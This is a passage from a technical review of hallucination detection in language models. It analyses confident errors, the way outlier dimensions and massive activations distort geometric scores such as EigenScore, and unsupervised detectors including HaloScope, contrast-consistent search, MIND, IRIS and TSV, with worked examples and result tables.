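The rationale doesn't predict whether falsehood should raise or lower the score, or why a log-determinant should be the right summary. It also assumes that models generally process truth and falsehood differently, which *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives reason to doubt. That paper separates two kinds of wrong answer. In the first, the model has no strong association with the subject. For example, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". In the second, a strong but misleading association causes the error, as might happen if a model named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The hidden states for this second kind of error overlap with those for correct answers, because the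 model recalls both in a similar way.

The best evidence for a reaction to false content comes from the paired articles about the dinosaur Big Al. The true version calls the fossil an Allosaurus and the false version a Tyrannosaurus. Both continue with the same eight tokens, "specimen called 'Big Al'. The", and the log self-attention of every one is higher in the false version, by 0.53 on average.

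But the text before these words may matter because it matches the prompt, even if the model cannot determine which version is true. The prompt contains reference articles about the program, and the true version repeats names from them. A token that matches a reference may attend more to it and less to itself, which would lower self-attention in the true version.

A better test would use pairs of short statements that differ only in one name or date, with no reference text. Some pairs would replace a true name with a false one, and others would replace a common true name with a rarer true one. If the score changes only when the new name is false, it responds to falsehood and not just to unusual words. The change should also disappear for facts the model never learned.

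### Confidently wrong answers

As the Stanley Cup example showed, no measure of spread can detect a false answer that the model gives every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such self-consistent hallucinations and clip extreme values in the hidden states partly to reduce them. Li and colleagues exclude confidently wrong answers from their scope and suggest using fact-checking or external knowledge to catch them.

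A model can be confidently wrong because it learned a misconception, but it can also be confidently wrong when it knows the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model then answered incorrectly.

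They measured certainty by the first token's probability, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, since Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as Gemma-2-9B.

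These errors also seem to be systematic. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors from the child's message with those from a dialogue between two students. For Llama on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, 27% of the two groups' combined questions appeared in both. For random groups of wrong answers, the overlap was about 4%. *HACK* (2025) studies the same type of error and separates it from confident errors that come from missing or incorrect knowledge.

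Simhi and colleagues didn't test EigenScore, but it relies on disagreement between samples, as semantic entropy does, so it probably misses many of the same errors. If, for example, 30% of wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as correct answers, and the score separates the other 70% perfectly, the AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and a better geometric measure of spread can't raise it.

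### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, could make confident errors more common. Once the model has written an argument for a wrong answer, that answer becomes a likely continuation of the text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chain-of-thought prompting makes hallucinations harder to detect.

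On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%. It also cut the entropy of the model's probabilities over the answer options by almost three quarters. The AUROC for detecting errors from those probabilities fell from 0.860 to 0.774, so the remaining errors were harder to spot.

The main experiments used free-text answers from four models, each given three reasoning prompts on three question-answering datasets and a set of news summaries. With two ways of labelling answers as correct, this gives 96 comparisons for each score. The table shows how often reasoning lowered the AUROC. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published question-answering results for the plain "step by step" prompt only.

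| Score | AUROC fell, out of 96 | Mean AUROC, direct answers | Mean AUROC, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| EigenScore | 48 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| Hidden Score | 53 | 0.598 | 0.602 |
| Attention Score | 41 | 0.587 | 0.599 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 68 | 0.649 | 0.614 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally impairs detection, and that methods based on agreement between samples are more robust than those based on internal states. The geometric scores don't support that conclusion well. EigenScore's AUROC fell in half of the comparisons, as it would if reasoning had no consistent effect. AUROC fell least often for the Attention Score, which uses only internal states. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version, which has a model judge the answer, shows the clearest loss.

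The averages hide large changes in both directions. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, under the labelling rule based on similarity of meaning, EigenScore fell from 0.753 to 0.675 and the Attention Score from 0.674 to 0.607. With Llama-3.1-70B on PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things, EigenScore rose from 0.658 to 0.802 under the same rule. Results also varied by task, with the Attention Score falling in 22 of 72 comparisons on question answering but in 19 of 24 on news summaries.

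Even these figures are hard to interpret. None of the study's 288 question-answering AUROCs for the three geometric scores is below 0.5, although several are below 0.51. The researchers probably reversed a score whenever it ranked answers the wrong way. If so, a score that changes direction when the model reasons could appear to improve, even though it would be useless to a user with a fixed cut-off.

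The labels may also have changed along with the answers. On HaluEval, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 37% when answers were labeled by matching text, but from 40% to 77% when they were labeled by similarity of meaning. This large gap suggests that the similarity labels partly reflect the style or length of the new answers.

The study does show that reasoning changes the scores themselves. With reasoning, the Hidden and Attention Scores of Llama's wrong answers clustered tightly, so a cut-off chosen for direct answers may no longer work. Sampling can still reveal some errors. A model that reasoned step by step usually gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, but 3 of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore correctly named *The Kentuckian*.

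## Outlier dimensions and narrow-cone geometry

A hidden state often has thousands of coordinates, and a few of them can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Some geometric scores then depend almost entirely on those few coordinates, and may barely change even when answers differ in a way that matters.

### Three patterns that look alike

**Anisotropy** means that hidden states lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen tokens. It is close to 0 when directions are evenly spread and close to 1 when the cone is very narrow.

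An **outlier dimension** is a coordinate that is large across many tokens. A **massive activation** is a huge value in one coordinate of one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In one text run through Llama-2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That model's massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline.

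To check that massive activations and outlier dimensions were separate phenomena, Sun and colleagues applied an existing definition of outlier dimensions. A dimension qualifies if its values exceed 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers, on over 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 such dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none contained a massive activation.

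Massive activations also hardly change from text to text. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values didn't change accuracy. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, so they are unlikely to help detect whether an answer is true.

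### How much a few coordinates hold

Early evidence that a few coordinates account for most of the narrow cone comes from models with 768 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine similarity into the contribution of each coordinate. In GPT-2's last layer the average was 0.885, and three coordinates supplied 97% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6%.

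A large coordinate that is constant across tokens pushes every cosine towards 1 without changing which pairs of tokens are most alike, but one that varies changes the ranking of pairs by similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' word predictions.

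Newer models differ widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and reaching the same thresholds took hundreds of components.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, report a milder concentration in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest dimension held 9% of the variance on average (range 1% to 17%), and the top five together held 19%. But their measurements use the last layer by default, and massive activations have mostly faded by then. In Llama-2-7B, these activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers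 in Large Language Models*, traced the fading to values of opposite sign that gradually cancel them. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that nearly all the variance in the middle layers of all eight models lay in one direction. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence that concentration is mild for a score such as EigenScore, which uses a middle layer.

The two studies seem to disagree about Llama, probably because they used different tokens. Li and Subramani collected hidden states only for selected words, while Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all the tokens. Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker before the text, and the massive activation occurs at that marker, so none of the selected words would have it. Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds no marker by default, so the first word of a sentence can have the massive activation. If this explanation is right, a few tokens cause most of the apparent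 collapse.

### One inflated coordinate

To see how an outlier dimension affects each statistic, suppose three tokens have the hidden states (1, 0, 0, c), (0, 1, 0, c) and (0, 0, 1, c), where the last coordinate is the outlier. Their Gram matrix has the eigenvalues 1 + 3c², 1 and 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and equals the total squared length of the three vectors. The D-Score column uses a tolerance of 10.

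| c | Cosine of any two tokens | Trace | Effective rank | D-Score | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 303 | 1.50 | 1 | 5.71 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 30,003 | 1.07 | 1 | 10.31 |

The three tokens differ just as much in every row, but with c at 100 the cosine, the effective rank and the D-Score all make them look nearly identical. The log-determinant is more robust because it sums the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and the outlier affects only one of them. Making c ten times larger adds 4.6 to the sum, and the other two eigenvalues count as much as before. If the first three coordinates halve while c stays at 10, the trace falls by less than 1%, from 303 to 300.75, but the log-determinant falls from 5.71 to 2.93.

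Outliers affect some versions of effective rank more than others. Wang and colleagues use singular values, as the table does. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values and so give the largest one more weight. When c is 10, its formula gives 1.05 instead of 1.50. The paper found no consistent relationship between effective rank and hallucination across datasets. Outlier dimensions may be part of the reason, although it mainly used the final layer, where massive activations should distort effective rank less.

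### One massive first token

The Hidden Score is an average with one term per token, and the first token's term is the logarithm of its squared length. In Llama-2-7B, the two massive activations at one token average about 2,557 and 1,507 in size, which gives a squared length of 8.8 million and a term of 16.0. Suppose that every other token contributes 5:

| Tokens in the text | Hidden Score | Amount due to the massive token |
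|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 5.01 | 0.01 |

The term is nearly the same for every text, so it barely affects how texts of equal length rank. But its weight shrinks as the text gets longer, which gives short texts higher scores whether or not they are true. A second massive token that points in the same direction adds only an ordinary term, because the first has already accounted for that direction.

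The trace has no such protection. In a 100-token text where the other 99 tokens each have a squared length of 400, the first token accounts for 99.6% of the total.

*D-Score* sets its cutoff for counting singular values relative to the largest one, which a massive first token fixes at about 3,000 for every text. With a tolerance of 100, for instance, the score is then the number of singular values above 30. Doubling all the ordinary hidden states would raise that number, even though the ratio was meant to remove this dependence on size.

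EigenScore and the OpenHalDet version by Li and colleagues use only hidden states from the answers, so both leave out the first token of the prompt. Either could still include massive activations, which in Mistral-7B also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". If some of the ten sampled answers end in a period and others don't, part of their measured spread may come from punctuation.

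### What each remedy removes

Subtracting the average token removes an outlier dimension completely if its value is the same for every token. It works badly on a massive activation. If one of 100 tokens has a value of 2,557 and the others are near zero, the average is about 26. Subtracting it leaves the large value at 2,531 and moves each of the others to about −26, which adds about 650 to that token's squared length. EigenScore instead subtracts the average of each hidden state's coordinates, which removes neither kind of outlier.

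Scaling every hidden state to length 1 stops a massive token from dominating the trace. It doesn't help with an outlier dimension, and it takes away the log-determinant's advantage. In the three-token example, the outlier makes each vector longer, so scaling shrinks the informative coordinates. The log-determinant falls from 0 without an outlier to −8.1 when c is 10 and −17.3 when c is 100. Treating the outlier dimension before scaling is safer.

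Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both estimated from a sample of unlabeled text. This gives every coordinate the same variance, and in their tests it brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity. After standardization, a massive activation that occurs at one token in 100 has a value of about 10, which is small compared with the typical length of about 64 for a standardized vector with 4,096 coordinates.

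Dropping the first token is enough for Llama-2-13B, where massive activations occur only at that token. In Llama-2-7B, they also occur at the first period or newline, which would remain. Its large term would then enter the Hidden Score in full, because the first token would no longer account for the direction of the massive activations.

A list of affected coordinates from one model also cannot be reused for another. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between their sets of three largest coordinates. The position of the affected token can vary too, and smaller models show the same pattern at values below the usual threshold of 100. Measuring where the large values are in each model is better than assuming they are at the first token.

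Winsorizing replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself. Chakraborty and colleagues limited values in the five highest-variance dimensions to within three standard deviations of the mean, and the ranking of their eight models by effective rank did not change. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but a detector has to rank answers from one model. The method is also weaker against massive activations, because they increase the standard deviation that sets the limit. In the 100-token example, it would reduce the activation of 2,557 only to about 790.

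### Feature clipping

To set the limits for feature clipping, Chen and colleagues keep a bank of 3,000 recent token embeddings from the model's second-to-last layer. For each coordinate, they find the cut-offs for the top and bottom 0.2% of values in the bank, which is about six values at each end. They then replace any new value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself.

Clipping was proposed to reduce overconfident answers, not to repair the covariance matrix. As described, it couldn't repair the matrix, because EigenScore uses hidden states from the middle layer, and clipping a later layer can't affect those states for the same text. Clipping can therefore change the score only by changing which answers the model samples.

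The ablation fits this reading, because lexical similarity, which compares only the wording of the sampled answers, gained slightly more from clipping than EigenScore did. The table gives AUROCs without and with clipping, using labels based on similarity of meaning.

| Model and dataset | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 0.748 → 0.766 | 0.793 → 0.804 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 0.738 → 0.748 | 0.759 → 0.765 |
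| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 0.712 → 0.726 | 0.753 → 0.765 |
| OPT-6.7B, Natural Questions | 0.715 → 0.724 | 0.771 → 0.779 |

The gains from clipping are small and depend on how the cut-offs are set. With cut-offs taken from the current input alone, EigenScore's AUROC with LLaMA-7B was 0.781 on CoQA and 0.748 on Natural Questions, worse than with no clipping. Cut-offs computed in advance from a batch of inputs gave 0.799 and 0.753, so they helped on CoQA but not on Natural Questions.

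The printed examples also give reason for caution about clipping. When asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky", LLaMA-7B answered Freddie Mercury every time. With clipping, one of the ten answers correctly named Clare Torry, but the EigenScore stayed well below the threshold for a hallucination. When asked who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*, the model answered Edward Kenway every time. With clipping, it gave several different names, and EigenScore flagged the answer. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the reference answer is "third-person perspective". But Edward Kenway is the game's main character, so clipping made the model's answers vary more on a question it had answered correctly.

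### The missing test

No one seems to have published a test of whether removing outlier dimensions or massive activations from the hidden states improves a geometric score's AUROC. The clipping results can't show this, because clipping also changes the model's answers. The closest evidence is Hoche and colleagues' finding that EigenScore did better with cosine similarities than with covariances, but that change rescales every hidden state, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers.

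Results by layer are weak evidence that outliers are not the main problem. If massive activations were limiting the scores based on the Gram matrix, those scores should do best in the final layers on every subject. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, layers 30 and 31 were the best for math, and the Hidden Score reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe math errors. But on history and counting, layers 14 to 16 were the best for both the Gram matrix scores and the Attention Score.

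A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could save the hidden states for one set of labelled answers, then compute each score before and after standardizing the coordinates or dropping the massive tokens. The answers and labels would stay the same, so any difference in AUROC would come from the change to the hidden states.

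## Finding a hallucination subspace in unlabelled answers

The methods described so far score each question or answer separately. HaloScope, by Du and colleagues, pools a model's answers to many different questions and looks for the directions in which their hidden states vary most. It assumes that these directions separate false answers from true ones. If they do, a company could build a detector from its chatbot's logs without paying anyone to check the answers.

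### From a pool of answers to a classifier

Du and colleagues build the detector in seven steps:

1. **Collect answers.** The model answers each of N questions once, and nobody labels the answers. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, N is 512.
2. **Extract one vector per answer.** The model reads the question and answer together, and the last token's hidden state at one layer becomes the vector fᵢ.
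3. **Center the vectors.** The average of all N vectors is subtracted from each.
4. **Find the main directions.** A singular value decomposition of the N vectors gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by how much the answers vary along them. Each has a singular value σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The first k directions span the hallucination subspace.
5. **Score each answer** by its squared projections onto these directions: ζᵢ = (1/k)(σ₁(fᵢ·v₁)² + … + σₖ(fᵢ·vₖ)²).
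6. **Split the pool.** Answers that score above a threshold T get the pseudo-label "hallucinated", and the rest get "truthful". A pseudo-label is a label that a program assigns without checking the facts.
7. **Train a classifier.** A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the vectors.

### The projection on four points

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, and four answers lie at (5, 2), (1, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Their average is (2, 2), and subtracting it gives the centered points in the table. The squared first coordinates of the centered points add up to 12, the squared second coordinates to 2, and the products of the two coordinates to zero. The first direction is therefore (1, 0), with a singular value of √12 ≈ 3.46, and the second is (0, 1), with a singular value of √2 ≈ 1.41.

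| Answer | Centered point | Squared projection on v₁ | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 9 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| D | (−1, 0) | 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

With k = 1, any threshold between 3.5 and 31.2 marks A as hallucinated and the others as truthful. The calculation shows that A is unusual, but not that it is false.

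Squaring also discards the sign of the projection, so a new answer with the centered position (−3, 0) would score as high as A, although it lies on the same side as B, C and D. A classifier trained on the four pseudo-labels would probably learn that hallucinations lie to the right, so it would not flag this answer. This may be one reason the classifier did better than the projection score used directly on all four datasets with LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

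### When the greatest variance is not about truth

In slides presenting the method, Du and colleagues argue that truthful answers lie close to the average, so the first direction must point towards the hallucinations to capture the most variance. Whether it points that way depends partly on how common hallucinations are.

Suppose that truthful and hallucinated answers form two tight groups a distance Δ apart. If 20% of the answers are hallucinated, centering puts the hallucinated group 0.8Δ from the origin and the truthful group 0.2Δ from it, so hallucinated answers score 16 times as high after squaring. If half are hallucinated, both groups are 0.5Δ from the origin and every answer gets the same score, even though the direction separates the groups perfectly. If 80% are hallucinated, the truthful answers get the high scores and the pseudo-labels are reversed.

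When hallucinations are very rare, the first direction may reflect topic instead of truth. If a share π of the answers is hallucinated, the gap Δ between hallucinated and truthful answers contributes π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance, or 0.0475Δ² when π is 5%. Two equally common topics a distance D apart contribute 0.25D², which is larger unless Δ is at least 2.3 times D.

This calculation assumes the two groups differ only in their average position. If hallucinated answers are also more scattered than truthful ones, the score could still work when half the pool is hallucinated.

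Length and format can dominate the variance, just as topic can. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the first period in a text has massive activations. If some answers end with that period and others end with a word, the first direction could mostly separate answers by whether they end in a period.

### The 2024 results

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension dataset. They counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer, measured by the learned metric BLEURT, was above 0.5. The table gives AUROCs. Contrast-consistent search, explained below, also trains a classifier without labelled answers. Its figures are for a version trained on the models' own answers.

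| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| | Lexical similarity | 0.557 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.444 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| | EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.717 | 0.464 |
| | Contrast-consistent search | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| | HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
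| OPT-6.7B | Perplexity | 0.591 | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.640 |
| | Lexical similarity | 0.497 | 0.711 | 0.666 | 0.603 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.520 | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| | EigenScore | 0.418 | 0.701 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
| | Contrast-consistent search | 0.639 | 0.539 | 0.580 | 0.646 |
| | HaloScope | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.810 |

HaloScope does best in every case, but its lead varies widely. With LLaMA-2, it beats lexical similarity by only 0.014 on TriviaQA and 0.017 on CoQA, but it beats the next-best method by 0.107 on TruthfulQA and 0.137 on TyDiQA-GP. TruthfulQA is hard for sampling baselines because a model may repeat the same misconception in every sample.

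The method also worked on larger models. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.804 for LLaMA-2-13B-chat and 0.824 for OPT-13B. On news summaries, its AUROC with LLaMA-2-7B was 0.758, compared with 0.714 for contrast-consistent search.

Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true labels of the same pool. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, its AUROC was 0.810, only 0.024 above HaloScope's. When they reduced the pool from 512 answers to 500, HaloScope's AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.755, but with only 200 answers it was 0.761. Removing 12 answers is unlikely to have that much effect, so differences of about 0.03 on this test set of about 200 questions may be due to chance, including the gap between the classifier and HaloScope.

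### The labels that HaloScope still needs

Du and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs from each dataset to set the layer, k and the threshold T. For TruthfulQA, that is about one labelled answer for every five unlabelled ones. They labelled the answers without hand annotation, by automatically comparing them with reference answers. A company with only chatbot logs would have no reference answers.

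A set of 100 answers is also small for this purpose. If half the answers are hallucinated and the true AUROC is 0.75, the standard error is about 0.05. A search over 32 layers and ten values of k would compare 320 combinations, before trying different thresholds.

These labels can't explain all of HaloScope's success, though. Du and colleagues replaced the projection score with other ways of assigning pseudo-labels and tuned each version on the same validation set. On TruthfulQA, the projection gave an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.691 for pseudo-labels from contrast-consistent search and 0.660 for those from semantic entropy. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the subspace itself is useful.

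Du and colleagues also seem to have used the test answers to choose where in each model to take the hidden states from. The output of a whole layer worked best for LLaMA-2, but the output of the feedforward network worked better for OPT-6.7B, with an AUROC on TruthfulQA of 0.732 instead of 0.690. They used the better location for each model, and the figures in this comparison are identical to the main results, so the OPT results are probably a little too high.

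### Layer, number of directions and transfer

With LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, the AUROC rises until the middle layers, roughly 8 to 14, and then declines. Summing the scores across all layers reduces the AUROC to 0.658. Moderate values of k work best in the range 1 to 10, which suggests that the useful information is not all in the first direction. Weighting the directions by their singular values matters less, since an unweighted score still gives an AUROC of 0.772.

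To test transfer, Du and colleagues used the subspace from TriviaQA answers to assign pseudo-labels to TruthfulQA answers. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.763, close to the original 0.786. But they trained the classifier on TruthfulQA answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished detector works on a new dataset. The two datasets also use the same prompt, so a direction that reflects answer format could transfer as easily as one that reflects truth. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between the unlabelled pool and the test data can hurt the method.

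### Contrast-consistent search

Before HaloScope, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding truth in hidden states without labels. CCS replaces labels with the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For the question "Are cats mammals?", CCS makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". It normalizes the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts separately, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. It then trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing

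(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that swaps true and false can have the same loss, so experimenters usually use labels to decide which end of the scale means "true".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so the researchers also ran experiments.

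In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla-70B was asked whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 trained probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes learned to predict that opinion.

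These results matter for HaloScope because principal component analysis, the technique behind its projection, failed in the same way. Principal component analysis also does nearly as well as CCS under normal conditions, which suggests that much of CCS's success comes from prominent directions and little from its consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues did not test HaloScope directly, since they applied principal component analysis to differences between paired texts, whereas HaloScope applies it to single answers. But their results are a good reason to try HaloScope on a pool with a deliberate distraction, such as a random word at the end of each prompt.

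*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS by clustering the hidden states as part of normalization, which is meant to also remove other prominent features. This can help only if the unwanted features show up as clusters.

### Matching names in Wikipedia

MIND, which Su, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (2024), gets its pseudo-labels from Wikipedia. It cuts off an article and has the model write the next sentence. It labels that sentence truthful if the names in it match those in the original, and hallucinated if they don't. A classifier then learns to predict these labels from the model's hidden states.

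MIND therefore labels a sentence by comparing it with the original article, although a sentence can differ from the article and still be true. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) gives the example of a model writing that Marie Curie was the first woman to win the Davy Medal. This is true, but MIND labels it a hallucination because the names don't match.

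In their tests, MIND's average accuracy was between 51% and 54% on three datasets, close to guessing. But they used Llama-3.1-8B to read text from other sources, while MIND is designed to read the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. MIND did much better in the OpenHalDet benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.783 on question answering with two Qwen3 models, but Li and colleagues trained that version on true labels, so those results don't test the pseudo-labels either.

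*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) also labels its training data automatically, but with three signals that draw on reference answers and the source passage. The trained probe doesn't need these signals at test time, but the method can't be used where no reference answers exist.

### The model's own confidence as a label

Srey, Wu and Luu propose a method called IRIS, which uses the model's stated confidence in place of a label. They ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check a statement step by step and then give the probability that it is correct. They train a small classifier to predict this probability from the hidden state of the last token in the written check, rather than from the statement itself.

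Because the model's confidence is often wrong, the training target is a mixture of the stated probability and the classifier's current prediction:

target = β × stated probability + (1 − β) × prediction

If β is 0.8, for example, a stated probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.4 give a target of 0.8. The classifier's predictions can therefore partly override labels that don't fit the general pattern. The loss function also gives a smaller penalty when a prediction differs from a doubtful label.

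The results are accuracies, not AUROCs. True-False contains short factual statements, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT answers, and HELM contains continuations of Wikipedia articles. The last row is for a classifier trained on the same hidden states as IRIS but with true labels.

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| Asking the model to reason and then judge | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
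| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| SAPLMA (true labels) | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| IRIS features with true labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

IRIS comes close to the labelled classifier on True-False but falls 6 to 9 points short on the other two datasets. On True-False, it is only 3 points more accurate than asking the model, so most of its success there comes from the model's ability to check statements.

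Some of the HaluEval2 results may be misleading. On its open-domain questions, IRIS and both classifiers trained on labels have an accuracy of exactly 93.22%, and on its biomedical questions IRIS and SAPLMA both have 59.64%. The most likely explanation is that the methods with identical scores gave every answer in the group the same label, which can produce high accuracy without detecting anything.

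IRIS doesn't need several sampled answers, but the model has to write out its reasoning for every statement, which takes much longer than a single pass. The model will also state a high probability for a misconception it has learned strongly, so the training labels will be wrong in the cases where a user most needs help.

### Successors to HaloScope

Some of the same researchers later found that a few labelled answers help more than a better method for using only unlabelled ones. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) add a learned vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), to the hidden states at an intermediate layer. They train it on 32 or 64 labelled answers so that truthful and hallucinated answers form separate clusters in the final layer. They then assign pseudo-labels to unlabelled answers, keep the 128 answers with the most confident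 pseudo-labels and train again. Like HaloScope, TSV uses another 100 labelled pairs for validation.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| | HaloScope | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| | SAPLMA (all labels) | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| | TSV | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
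| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.512 |
| | HaloScope | 0.813 | 0.734 | 0.766 | 0.657 |
| | SAPLMA (all labels) | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.679 |
| | TSV | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.738 |

HaloScope still performs well above chance on these newer models, but on Llama-3.1-8B it does no better than perplexity on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. It also trails SAPLMA by at least 0.075 on those two datasets, compared with a gap of 0.024 in the original comparison with a labelled classifier.

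Most of TSV's gain comes from the labelled answers. Without any pseudo-labels, it reaches an AUROC of 0.809 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, and the pseudo-labels add 0.033. Adding too many pseudo-labels lowers the AUROC. On TriviaQA, it fell from 0.840 with 128 pseudo-labels, of which 89.1% were correct, to 0.810 with the largest selection tested, of which 87.0% were correct. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that no one has systematically studied how noisy training labels affect hallucination detectors, so it is hard to predict how accurate pseudo-labels need to be.

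In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) find a subspace without using any answers. They decompose the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token, and keep the 5% of directions that affect those scores least, or about 205 directions when the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. They interpret these directions as holding the model's reasoning, since they have little effect on its choice of words. A classifier trained on labelled answers then takes the hidden states' components along these directions as input, so HARP is a supervised probe.

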